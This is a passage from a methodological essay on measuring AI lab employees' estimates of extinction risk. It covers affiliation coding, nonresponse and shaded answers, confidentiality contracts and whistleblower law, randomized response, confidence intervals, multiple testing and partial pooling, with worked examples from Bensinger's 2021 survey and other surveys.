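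The team will still have to look up non-respondents' affiliations, and it should look up those of a random sample of respondents in the same way. Comparing the sample's lookups with the respondents' own answers shows how often the lookups are wrong and gives estimates of *a* and *b* for the correction formula. The coders shouldn't see anyone's risk estimate while they work.

Looking people up can also carry legal duties. European data protection law required Abdalla and colleagues to notify the authors they had selected and let them withdraw. Nine withdrew, and the team removed another 11 it couldn't reach. The team also withheld figures for companies with fewer than five authors. A survey that reports a "both" group of three people at a named lab may reveal who they are, so surveys should combine small groups across labs.

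Researchers should then report the results under each reasonable rule. Suppose 300 people answer a survey. Forty work only at a lab, and 14 of them are concerned. Another 20 hold posts at both a lab and a university, and 10 of them are concerned. Another 15 left a lab within the past two years, and 9 of them are concerned. The other 225 have no such connection, and 90 of them are concerned.

| Who counts as lab staff | Lab staff concerned | Others concerned | Gap |
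|---|---|---|---|
| Only people who work solely at a lab | 35% of 40 | 42% of 260 | −7 points |
| Also people with posts at both | 40% of 60 | 41% of 240 | −1 point |
| Also people who left within two years | 44% of 75 | 40% of 225 | +4 points |

Each row is a defensible answer to whether lab staff are more worried than other researchers, but the direction of the gap differs between rows. With groups this small, chance could explain any of the three gaps. A survey ten times larger with the same proportions would greatly reduce the role of chance, but the sign of the gap would still depend on the coding rule.

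## What lab staff are free and willing to say

A coding rule can only sort people who answer the survey and name an employer. A lab employee may never receive the invitation, or may decline it. She may also answer but hide where she works, or *shade* her answer by giving a lower (or higher) risk estimate than she believes.

Suppose 150 staff at a lab and 1,350 other researchers would all answer a survey honestly if nothing prevented them, and 40% of each group are concerned. Something then affects 20 of the 60 concerned lab staff.

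| What the 20 do | Lab staff concerned | Others concerned | Everyone concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly and name the lab | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Never receive the survey, or decline it | 31% | 40% | 39% |
| Answer but leave the employer blank | 31% | 40% | 40% |
| Answer but say they are academics | 31% | 41% | 40% |
| Say 5% when they believe 20% | 27% | 40% | 39% |

The overall figure barely moves, but a gap of 9 to 13 points opens between two groups with the same views.

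Shading is the hardest of these problems to detect, because a shaded answer looks like any other. A staff list shows whether missing people were never invited or chose not to answer, and the survey team can publish how many respondents left their employer blank. ESPAI respondents answered an average of 96% of the ordinary questions they saw, but AI Impacts leaves demographic questions out of that figure, so it doesn't show how many people withheld their workplace. Nobody in Bensinger's 2021 survey gave DeepMind as their employer, which could mean that its staff weren't invited, didn't answer or left their employer blank.

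### What the contracts restrict

Three kinds of contract clause or company rule could limit what lab staff say. A confidentiality clause stops staff from disclosing non-public information. A non-disparagement clause stops them from criticising the company. An outside-communication rule requires them to get approval before they talk to journalists or other outsiders about their work.

Confidentiality can cover much more than trade secrets. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders distinguishes trade secrets from confidential information. Trade secrets are details of how systems work that would help a competitor copy them. Confidential information is anything non-public about the company, including internal discussions and safety measures that give no competitive advantage.

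Even under that broad definition, an anonymous answer to ESPAI's extinction question probably wouldn't breach a confidentiality clause. The employee may draw on test results that outsiders haven't seen, but nobody could infer those results from an answer of "20%". She also wouldn't be criticising her employer, since the question is about AI in general. A breach would be more likely if she wrote in a comment box that her team's latest evaluation had frightened her, or if the survey asked how dangerous her own company's models were.

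An outside-communication rule is more of a problem, because it could apply to taking part in the survey at all, whatever answers a staff member gives. Much depends on the exact wording, and a particular contract could be stricter than usual. A survey team can ask each lab in writing whether staff may take part, quote the reply in the invitation, and drop the comment boxes from the survey.

Employees may be more cautious than their contracts require, especially if they remember what happened at OpenAI in 2024. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, putting nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The case is good evidence of the pressure on someone leaving OpenAI in 2024, but weak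 evidence of the terms current staff at any lab work under in 2026.

According to TechRepublic, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter about two weeks after OpenAI's exit agreements came to light. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns". They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms for criticism about risk, set up an anonymous reporting channel, let staff raise concerns publicly if they protect trade secrets, and not retaliate against people who go public with confidential information after other channels have failed. In the reply Engadget quotes, OpenAI agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" but did not accept any of these requests.

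Five of the 13 signers still worked at a lab. Four of them, all at OpenAI, withheld their names, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his. Only two of the eight former employees signed anonymously. These numbers are tiny, and AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, says the signers came together through conversations that followed Kokotajlo's public statement, so they weren't a cross-section of lab staff. Still, even among people who cared enough to sign a public letter, most of those with a lab job to lose withheld their names.

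### Where the law stands

California's AI safety law, SB 53, protects some lab employees who report dangers. Under the text FindLaw lists as current from January 2026, a developer may not prevent or punish certain disclosures to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, the employee's superiors or a colleague with authority to investigate. The list does not include survey teams or the public.

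The content of a survey answer doesn't meet the law's requirements either. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals a "specific and substantial danger" from her employer's activities, or a breach of the state's rules for frontier developers. Under the law, a catastrophic risk must involve an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage. Extinction would qualify, but a 20% estimate of extinction risk from AI worldwide doesn't identify anything a particular company has done.

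Many lab staff also fall outside the main protection. It applies to a "covered employee", which FindLaw describes as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that other employees are protected only when they report violations of SB 53 itself. It adds that the boundary of "covered employee" is unclear and that the law covers only people with contracts under California law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies.

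At the federal level, six senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025, which would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. Senator Chuck Grassley tried to pass it quickly by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that the bill could leave out outside evaluators whom labs hire to test models, and employees who report violations of state AI law. A separate draft from Representative Obernolte's office, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, has a section on retaliation.

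Passing the federal bill would probably change little for surveys. PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the protected disclosures as those made internally or to regulators, the Justice Department or Congress. Senator Grassley's office likewise describes the problem as agreements that discourage staff from approaching the federal government.

None of this makes it illegal to answer a survey. But an employer who punished someone for answering would probably not break these whistleblower laws, though other employment law might apply. A survey team therefore can't promise lab staff whistleblower protection, and has to protect them through how it collects and publishes the data.

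### Reasons that have nothing to do with contracts

Some other explanations for silence have evidence behind them, but many are guesses.

| Possible reason | What is documented | What is conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | Some signers of the 2024 letter said they feared it | How many survey invitees feel the same |
| Equity | Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign | That current staff shade their estimates to protect their shares |
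| Being identifiable | Four of five current employees signed the 2024 letter anonymously | That staff worry about colleagues recognising their survey answers |
| Press policy | Some staff who comment publicly add that they speak only for themselves | That staff treat a survey like a call from a journalist |
| Loyalty | No direct evidence | That staff avoid answers that might embarrass colleagues |
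| Lack of time | Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face ignored ESPAI partly to avoid extra work | That being busy explains the low industry response rate |

Fear of retaliation can spread among staff even when nobody can prove it happened. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company alleged misconduct, which she denies, and said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, argue that almost nobody can prove such a firing was retaliation, and that remaining staff take it as a warning.

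Fear of being identified is reasonable even when a survey doesn't ask for names. Suppose 30 people at one lab respond, and the published data give each person's employer, gender (two options), region of first degree (three) and seniority (four). Gender, region and seniority have 24 possible combinations. If respondents fell into these at random, about nine would be the only person in their combination. A manager who knew that the lab's only senior woman with a European first degree had taken part could look up her risk estimate.

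### More than 1,100 signatures

Some lab staff are willing to speak publicly. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By the next day, there were more than 1,200 signers, including senior executives (Fortune, 2026).

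The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved the *Pacing the Frontier* list on launch day, when it had 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones. Some named signers added comments that were much riskier to make than giving a number in a survey. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his own company was contributing to a race that makes existential risks much more likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called the industry's course "an insane and suicidal thing to do". David Clyde, who works on model training at OpenAI, said he was afraid of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future.

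These comments show that at least some lab staff can talk about catastrophe. But they are weaker evidence about whether staff would contradict their employers, because signing this letter didn't require it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, and Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an OpenAI statement that supported developing such tools. Even so, 24% of the signers withheld their names.

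An earlier letter on military AI is a better test of independence because signing it took more nerve, although it wasn't about extinction. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that staff called for limits while their two companies were reportedly negotiating an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected.

Readers also can't infer a risk estimate from a signature on *Pacing the Frontier*, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it, and so could someone who puts it at 50%. Nate Kratzer of Meta signed although he thinks the most likely outcomes are good, and Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed although he doesn't think the present pace is dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google signed because he thinks a badly prepared slowdown could do more harm than good.

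Nobody knows how many employees saw the letter and decided not to sign, so the share who signed also can't be calculated. The signers include 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. Google accounts for 18% of the signers from these three companies, but about 88% of the three companies' papers in the count by Strauss and colleagues. A sample of people willing to speak up would consist mostly of Anthropic and OpenAI staff.

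Jacob Coxon signed under his own name while he worked at Anthropic. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that when he resigned in September, he said the people developing AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity this decade. This is one man's account of what his colleagues think, and "could" might mean a 1% chance or a 60% chance. Only a survey that his colleagues felt able to answer honestly would show how common the belief is.

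### Whether worry keeps people quiet

Worried staff may keep quiet because they have more to lose if someone identifies them, since a high estimate is more likely than a low one to embarrass an AI company. On the other hand, a worried employee may see a survey as an easy way to warn people, and AI Impacts thinks safety researchers are probably keener than others to take part. At a company whose leaders talk openly about catastrophe, staff who think the danger is overblown might even be the ones who feel out of place.

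If 40% of a lab's staff are concerned, the survey would show 31% concerned at a selection ratio of 0.67 and 50% at a ratio of 1.5.

Both effects could operate in the same lab. Suppose a lab has 1,000 staff, and 400 are concerned. Of those 400, 100 work on safety, where talking about risk is part of the job, and 30% of them answer the survey. Only 5% of the other 300 answer, because they fear standing out in their teams. If 10% of the 600 unconcerned staff answer, there are 45 concerned respondents and 60 unconcerned ones, so 43% of respondents are concerned, close to the true 40%. But two-thirds of the concerned respondents come from the safety teams, which contain only a quarter of the concerned staff. Using this survey to compare safety teams with the rest of the lab would therefore give a badly wrong answer.

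To find out whether fear matters, a survey team could randomly vary how much privacy it offers. Half of the invited lab staff would get an ordinary invitation, and half would get one promising that an outside body will hold the data. Here are the possible results with 500 people in each half:

| | Answers | Concerned | Unconcerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary invitation | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| More privacy, if worried staff had been declining | 70 | 35 | 35 |
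| More privacy, if worried staff had been shading | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| More privacy, if it changes nothing | 50 | 15 | 35 |

The concerned share rises from 30% to 50% in both the second and third rows, so the percentages alone can't distinguish staff declining to answer from staff shading their answers. The number of answers can, but the difference between 50 and 70 answers is only about two standard errors, so a real test would need more than 500 people in each half.

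The last row is ambiguous. Worried staff might have been willing to answer all along, or they might not have believed the stronger promise. Pressing a random sample of non-respondents for an answer, as Hansen and Hurwitz proposed, would help distinguish these explanations. If the people who answer only after this effort are less worried than the original respondents, worried staff were probably more willing to answer from the start. If they are more worried, worry probably kept people from answering. Academics should be followed up in the same way, to show whether the pattern is specific to labs.

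### Making an honest answer safer

The simplest protection is to have a third party, such as a university data archive, hold the names and answers and give the survey team only tables. Team members, who may include friends or former colleagues of respondents, then can't look up anyone's answers. Paying respondents usually requires knowing who they are, so payment details should be collected on a separate form with no link to the answers. Invitations should go to personal email addresses where possible, since an employer may be able to read a work account.

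The published tables can still reveal individual answers. A minimum group size, such as ten, is a sensible start, but readers can sometimes work out a smaller group's results by subtraction. Suppose a team reports that 14 of 40 people who work only at labs are concerned, then reports 16 of 42 after adding those who also hold a university post. The difference shows that there were two such people and that both are concerned. Publishing results under several affiliation rules makes this more likely, so the team should check the differences between tables as well as the tables themselves. A minimum size also doesn't protect a unanimous group. If all 12 respondents at a lab are concerned, reporting "100%" reveals what each of them said.

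### Hiding each answer behind a die

All these measures require respondents to trust somebody. *Randomised response*, which the economist Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, requires much less trust, because even the survey team doesn't know whether a particular answer is true.

In one version of randomized response, each respondent privately rolls a die before answering whether she puts the risk at 10% or more. If she rolls a 1 she says yes, and if she rolls a 6 she says no, whatever she believes. On any other roll she tells the truth. She should use a physical die, since software could record the roll.

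One-sixth of people are forced to say yes, and two-thirds answer truthfully, so

observed share = 1/6 + 2/3 × true share

true share = (observed share − 1/6) ÷ 2/3

If 9 of 20 lab respondents say yes, the observed share is 45% and the estimated true share is 42.5%. A "yes" no longer proves that someone is concerned, but it still strongly suggests it. If the true share is 40%, about 77% of those who say yes are concerned, compared with 12% of those who say no.

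This method makes the estimate less precise. With 20 respondents and a true share of 40%, the expected share of yes answers is 43.3%, with a standard error of √(0.433 × 0.567 / 20), or about 11 points. Dividing by 2/3 to get the estimate raises the standard error to about 17 points, compared with 11 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. The team would need about 46 respondents to match the precision of 20 direct answers. In small samples the estimate can be negative, as it would be if only 3 of the 20 said yes.

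Using the die is worthwhile only if enough people would otherwise answer untruthfully. With 20 respondents and a true share of 40% who are concerned, the die gives a smaller typical error than a direct question only if at least a third of concerned staff would have answered "no" to the direct question. With 200 respondents, random error is smaller, and one in ten is enough. The method therefore suits a large survey across several labs better than a small group at one lab.

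The method also depends on people following the rules. An unconcerned engineer who rolls a 1 may dislike having to say that she sees a 10% risk of extinction, and a concerned one may still not trust the procedure. If half of the people who roll a 1 say no, a true share of 40% will be estimated as 27.5%. Testing the instructions on a few lab employees first would show whether staff understand them. The method also produces only the share above a chosen threshold, so it can't give a median, and it can't correct for people who never open the survey. Academics should roll the die too, because otherwise mistakes in following the rules will distort only the lab figure.

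## What a small group of insiders can show

Even with these protections, few lab staff are likely to answer a survey. No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to report separate extinction estimates for a large group of lab staff. Readers who want figures by employer have to go back to Rob Bensinger's May 2021 survey, which shows the uses and limits of answers from a handful of insiders.

### A few answers from OpenAI

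Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 answered. The first was how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because of too little technical safety research. The second was how likely the same outcome was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Both questions could include outcomes much milder than extinction.

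The OpenAI respondents weren't typical of the company. Bensinger's contact there posted the survey in an 85-person chat channel and asked people to reply only if they worked on long-term AI topics. The figure of 117 includes her guess at how many people in the channel worked on those topics.

Nobody gave DeepMind as their employer, and 17 of the 44 gave no employer at all. The comments on Bensinger's *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey* (2021), a post that invited readers to guess the results in advance, list the averages for the others:

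| Stated employer | Mean, first question | Mean, second question |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13% | 21% |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 19% | 27% |
| Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker | 16% | 35% |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, or elsewhere at Berkeley | 39% | 39% |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 70% | 80% |

Five people named MIRI, which leaves 22 for the other four rows. Bensinger's summary doesn't include the number who worked at OpenAI, but the averages limit it to a range. The four groups' means, weighted by group size, must match the published means for all 22 (about 19% and 28%). After allowing for rounding, they do so only if OpenAI had five to nine respondents and the Berkeley row had two or three.

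That is enough to show a very large difference. On the second question, the five MIRI answers had a mean of 80% and a median of 70%, which is possible only if all five were about 60% or higher. The OpenAI answers had a mean of 21% and a median of 26%, so at most one of them could have been that high. If employer had no bearing on the answers, a split this lopsided would come up less than once in a hundred tries. (The true odds are a little less impressive, because the 60% line comes from the data.)

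The six-point gap between OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute is another matter. One or two different respondents could have erased it.

The 17 people who gave no employer add more doubt. Their mean on the second question was 45%. If six people named OpenAI, and four of the 17 also worked there and averaged 45%, the OpenAI mean would be 30%, not 21%.

### Two surveys of the same community

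Nine months earlier, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett had surveyed a similar community. They wrote to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, and 75 answered. Their mean estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 23% and their median was 10%, compared with 40% and 30% on Bensinger's second question. The earlier estimates should have been higher, because that survey's question included deliberate misuse of AI and Bensinger's second question did not.

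Bensinger and Clarke discussed several explanations:

- **Who answered.** MIRI staff were 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey, but 1 of 43 in the earlier one.
- **The answer format.** Bensinger let people type any probability. The earlier survey offered a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal.
- **The wording.** "Existential catastrophe" sounds more extreme than a drastic loss of value, and some people may have read it as extinction.
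- **The sender.** Bensinger works at MIRI and puts a high probability on AI catastrophe, as many respondents knew.

The first explanation is the easiest to check. If MIRI staff had made up 1 in 43 of the people who named an employer, the mean for everyone who named one would have been about 29%. That is six points above the earlier survey's mean, and with groups this small, chance could explain the remaining difference. But the median for people who named an employer other than MIRI was 26%, well above 10%. MIRI staff therefore account for much of the gap in means but little of the gap in medians.

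Some of the 17 respondents who left their employer blank may also have worked at MIRI. If five or six of them did and held views typical of MIRI, and the rest resembled everyone else, the mean for the 17 would be about 45%, which matches the actual figure. This is only a guess, but it would mean that MIRI staff responded at a much higher rate than other people. Bensinger checked for this and found that MIRI accounted for 15% of invitations and 19% of responses, but his check included only people who named an employer.

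Differences between the two surveys can mislead anyone using them to compare labs with other workplaces. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett did not write to OpenAI or DeepMind, so their median of 10% might be taken as a non-lab figure. Setting it against OpenAI's 26% in Bensinger's survey would suggest that lab staff are far more worried, but OpenAI had the lowest mean of the five organisations in that survey on both questions.

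### How wide the margins are

For a share of a small group, the Wilson interval is a good default. If *x* of *n* people are concerned, the 95% interval is

centre = (*x* + 1.92) / (*n* + 3.84)

margin = 1.96 × √(*x*(*n* − *x*)/*n* + 0.96) / (*n* + 3.84)

If 10 of 20 lab respondents are concerned, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 30% to 70%. The simpler textbook formula fails when none or all of the respondents are concerned. For 0 of 7 people, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 35%.

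Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would give more than 10% to something close to the first question in his survey. Among the safety and strategy researchers who named one of the five, 11 of 19 (58%) did. The interval, 36% to 77%, narrowly excludes 80%, so the prediction looks wrong. But the group is so small that leaving out its four strategy researchers changes the result. Of the 15 technical safety researchers who remain, 10 gave more than 10%, and the interval of 42% to 85% includes 80%, so the prediction could still be right.

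A median needs a different method, which is to sort the answers and count in from each end. With nine answers, the interval from the second-lowest to the second-highest contains the group's true median about 96% of the time. It misses only if at most one answer falls below the true median, or at most one above. Each answer has an even chance of falling on either side, so the probability of a miss is 2 × (1 + 9)/2⁹, or 3.9%. With five answers, even the full range from lowest to highest has only a 94% chance of containing the true median, so if five people named OpenAI, no 95% interval of this kind exists for their group's median.

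Before running a survey, a team should work out how many answers it needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Detecting a difference between 50% and 40% requires 385 people per group. If the non-lab group is very large, its sampling error is negligible and about 200 lab staff are enough. At a 15% response rate, getting 200 answers requires about 1,300 invitations. Most labs have fewer publishing researchers than that.

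A team that goes ahead with 20 lab respondents risks exaggerating the difference as well as missing it. Suppose the true shares are 50% at the labs and 40% elsewhere, and the non-lab group is very large. The survey has about a one in seven chance of finding a significant gap. To be significant, the observed gap has to be at least 22 points, more than double the true one. If teams publish only their significant results, the published gaps will be much too large.

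### Two intervals that overlap

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which subject experts and superforecasters read background material, debated each other and then forecast various catastrophes. The median forecast for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts (95% interval 0.49% to 10%) and 0.38% among superforecasters (95% interval 0.10% to 0.75%).

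The overlap between the two intervals, from 0.49% to 0.75%, doesn't justify concluding that the groups may not differ, because both medians would have to be wrong at once, in opposite directions. An interval for the difference itself is a better test. A ratio suits these estimates better than a subtraction because they spread over several orders of magnitude.

The experts' median is 7.9 times the superforecasters'. If both published intervals are roughly symmetrical on a log scale, the standard errors of the log medians are about 0.77 and 0.51, and the standard error of their difference is √(0.77² + 0.51²), or 0.92. The natural log of 7.9 is 2.07, so the 95% interval for the log ratio runs from about 0.25 to 3.9, which means a ratio between 1.3 and 48.

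The experts in the tournament therefore probably gave higher estimates, but the factor could be small or very large. The expert group was defined by subject knowledge, not employer, so the result is not direct evidence about labs. A lab group of similar size would probably leave the factor similarly uncertain, because AI researchers' risk estimates also vary enormously.

### One extreme answer, and several versions of the question

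Field opens his survey report with the views of two prominent researchers. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun thinks it is effectively zero. In a group of seven, replacing one person who holds LeCun's view with one who holds Yampolskiy's would raise the mean estimate by 14 percentage points. Among the 1,321 people who answered ESPAI's general extinction question, the same swap would raise it by less than 0.1 points.

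The median is safer than the mean, but in a small group one answer can still move it a lot. Suppose seven people answer 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50%. The median is 10%. If the first person had answered 99% instead of 0%, the median would be 20%. A reader should therefore ask to see every answer when a group has fewer than about ten people, if the answers can be shared without identifying anyone.

Large surveys often give different people different questions, so a small group may supply few answers to each one. If 40 lab staff took a survey built like ESPAI's 2023 round, about 19 of them would see the general extinction question, and nine or ten would see each of the other two versions. Even fewer would see each question about a particular milestone. Grace and colleagues asked each person about four of 39 tasks and got around 250 estimates per task. With the same design, 40 lab staff would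 give about four estimates per task.

Those four people would not have answered in the same format. Half of the ESPAI respondents gave the probability of a milestone by a fixed year, and the other half gave the year by which it would reach a fixed probability. Respondents using the first format put a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task 34 years away, while those using the second put it 17 years away. A large sample will be split about evenly between the formats, but in a group of ten lab staff, seven or more will get the same format about a third of the time. If seven got the second format, the group's average would be about three years earlier than with an even split because of the format alone.

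A survey team can avoid this by giving the same version to all lab respondents and a random part of the non-lab group. If it wants several versions, it can assign them in equal numbers within each lab.

Adjusting for differences between groups also makes estimates less precise. Field found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned, so a gap between labs and universities might come from differences in familiarity. Accounting for this requires comparing people with similar levels of familiarity, but dividing 20 lab respondents into three levels leaves about seven in each. If three of seven are concerned, the interval runs from 16% to 75%.

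### Fifty statements and three sectors

One survey reached a fair number of lab staff, but it covered safety practices rather than the probability of extinction. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 specialists and received 51 responses, including 25 from people at labs. They asked respondents to rate their agreement with 50 statements about what labs should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

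In the paper's main comparison, lab staff agreed more strongly overall (1.54) than academics (1.16) or people at think tanks and nonprofits (1.36). The paper reports both differences as highly significant, but it found no significant differences between sectors on individual statements.

The Mann–Whitney U test behind the headline doesn't support that much confidence. The test compares every member of one group with every member of the other and counts how often the first is higher. With 25 lab staff and 13 academics there are 325 pairs, so U can't exceed 325, but the published value is 325,295. The team must have compared individual ratings, as though all 2,285 came from different people.

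Ratings from one person tend to resemble each other, because some people agree with nearly everything. The usual correction divides the number of ratings by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of ratings per person and *ρ* is the correlation between two ratings by the same person. Each respondent gave about 45 ratings. If *ρ* were 0.2, the divisor would be 9.8, and 45 ratings would carry as much information as four or five independent ones. The correct standard errors would be about three times as large as the test assumed. Averaging each person's ratings first, then comparing 25 averages with 13, would have avoided the problem.

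The means are also in doubt. The paper's appendix gives each sector's mean for every statement. Averaged over the 50 statements, these are 1.42 for lab staff and 1.45 for academics, so lab staff no longer score higher. Weighting the statements by number of responses puts academics slightly further ahead. The appendix lists 11 academics where the text has 13, perhaps because respondents could choose more than one sector, but that can't explain why the lab mean differs, since both list 25 lab staff. The team withheld the sector data to protect anonymity, so outsiders can't check which figures are right. Until the team resolves the discrepancy, the survey isn't sound evidence that lab staff are keener on safety practices than academics.

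Schuett and colleagues handled the individual statements more carefully. A team that tests 50 statements at the 5% level should expect two or three significant results by chance, even if the two groups have identical views. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one would be 92%. A rough calculation from the published means and standard errors suggests that lab staff and everyone else differ by more than two standard errors on three statements, about what chance would produce. Lab staff were less keen on pausing the training of dangerous models and on notifying a government before deployment, and keener on letting labs scrutinise each other.

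A researcher looking for a striking finding could have published any of those three results. Schuett and colleagues instead used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter standard as the number of tests grows. For 50 tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.001, and it wasn't.

The correction also makes real differences harder to detect. Lab staff averaged 1.36 on pausing, and everyone else averaged 1.91. With groups of 25 and 22, that 0.55 gap would have had to be about 0.7 to meet the stricter standard. A lab's own staff might well be more reluctant to see its training runs stopped, and this survey can't rule that out. A team with a strong prior reason to care about one question should name that question in advance and test it alone.

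### When a large part of the group has answered

Schuett and colleagues argue that their small sample is less worrying than it looks, because the 92 people they invited make up much of a small field. There is a formula behind this argument. When *n* people are drawn at random from a population of *N*, the standard error shrinks by a factor of

√((*N* − *n*) / (*N* − 1))

This is the *finite-population correction*. If everyone answers, the factor is zero, because no answers are left to estimate. If 51 of 92 people answer, it is 0.67, which would cut the margin of error by a third.

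The finite population correction is valid only if the respondents are a random sample of the group, which is rarely true when people can decline a survey. Suppose a lab has 60 safety researchers, 30 of them answer, and 15 of those are concerned. The correction reduces the margin of error from 18 points to 13, giving an interval from 37% to 63%. But if concerned researchers were twice as likely to answer as unconcerned ones, the true figure would be 20 out of 60, or 33%, which is outside that interval. Without any assumption about the 30 who did not answer, the figure could be anywhere from 25% to 75%.

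Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that self-selection may have made their respondents less representative. The intervals in this section don't account for self-selection. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the audience at a Harvard event on AI existential risk gave a mean risk estimate of 50.5% before it began, compared with 16.2% in ESPAI. A larger audience of the same kind would have narrowed the interval around 50.5% without bringing the estimate closer to what AI researchers think.

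The finite population correction is appropriate for describing the 60 people at this lab this year. A study of whether people who work at labs tend to give higher risk estimates also concerns future staff and similar labs, so it should omit the correction even if all 60 answer.

### Borrowing strength from other groups

An analyst with several small groups can do better than treat each one in isolation. *Partial pooling* pulls each group's figure towards the average of all the groups, and pulls hardest on the smallest groups. The simplest version is

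pooled estimate = *w* × group's own figure + (1 − *w*) × overall average

*w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of respondents in the group, *σ* is the spread of individual answers within a group, and *τ* is the spread of the groups' true figures around the overall average. A multilevel model estimates *σ* and *τ* together from the data.

Suppose 40% of staff across several labs are concerned, and the labs' true figures typically differ from this by 10 points. At one lab, five of six respondents (83%) are concerned. For a yes-or-no answer near 40%, *σ*² is about 0.24, so *w* is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04), or 0.2, and the pooled estimate is 49%. If 50 of 60 respondents had been concerned, *w* would be 0.71 and the estimate would be 71%.

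Pooling reduces the typical error of the small lab's estimate from about 20 points, for a raw share from six people, to about 9. Pooling also guards against the most common misreading of small groups, which is to take the highest or lowest figure in a table at face value. Those extremes nearly always come from groups of five or six.

Pooling requires the analyst to assume that nothing known in advance sets one group apart. Bensinger's results show how this assumption can fail. If individual answers had a spread of 25 points and organisations a spread of 10, pooling would pull the MIRI mean from 80% down to about 58%, towards the survey's overall mean of 40%. But MIRI is known for warning about AI, and its high figure was expected. One reader who guessed the averages beforehand put MIRI at 60% on the second question and every other organisation between 8% and 18%. A better model would include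 a term for organisations like MIRI, so that it pulls each group towards similar groups.

The spread between groups, *τ*, is also hard to estimate from only three or four labs, and the pooled estimate is sensitive to it. For the lab where five of six respondents were concerned, the pooled estimate is 43% if *τ* is 5 points and 62% if *τ* is 20 points. An analyst should report the estimate for several values of *τ*.

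Pooling labs with universities shrinks the gap that the survey is trying to measure, so it needs particular care. Suppose 18 of 30 lab respondents (60%) are concerned, compared with 40% of a very large academic group. Pulling the lab figure towards the academic one with a *τ* of 10 points lowers it to 51% and cuts the gap from 20 points to 11. This may be a sensible estimate if there is already good reason to think the groups are similar, but readers who want to find out whether they are similar should also see the raw gap. It is usually better to pool the labs with each other, then compare their combined figure with the academic one.

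## One comparison worked from raw answers to a stated result

A survey team comparing a small lab group with a large non-lab group faces most of these problems at once. In this invented example, the team draws both groups from conference author lists, and 15% of each group responds. "Concerned" again means giving a risk estimate of at least 10%.

| | Invited | Answered | Concerned | Share concerned |
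|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | 200 | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| Non-lab | 2,000 | 300 | 120 | 40% |

The raw gap is 10 points, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/30 + 0.4 × 0.6/300), or 9.6 points. The 95% interval runs from about −9 to +29 points, so lab staff could be somewhat less worried than other researchers or far more worried.

About 91% of the variance comes from the 30 lab answers. Even if the team knew the non-lab figure exactly, the interval would still run from −8 to +28.

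### Changing one assumption at a time

Six of the 30 lab respondents also hold university posts, and four of those six are concerned. If the team counts all six as non-lab, 11 of 24 lab respondents (46%) and 124 of 306 others (41%) are concerned, and the gap falls to about 5 points.

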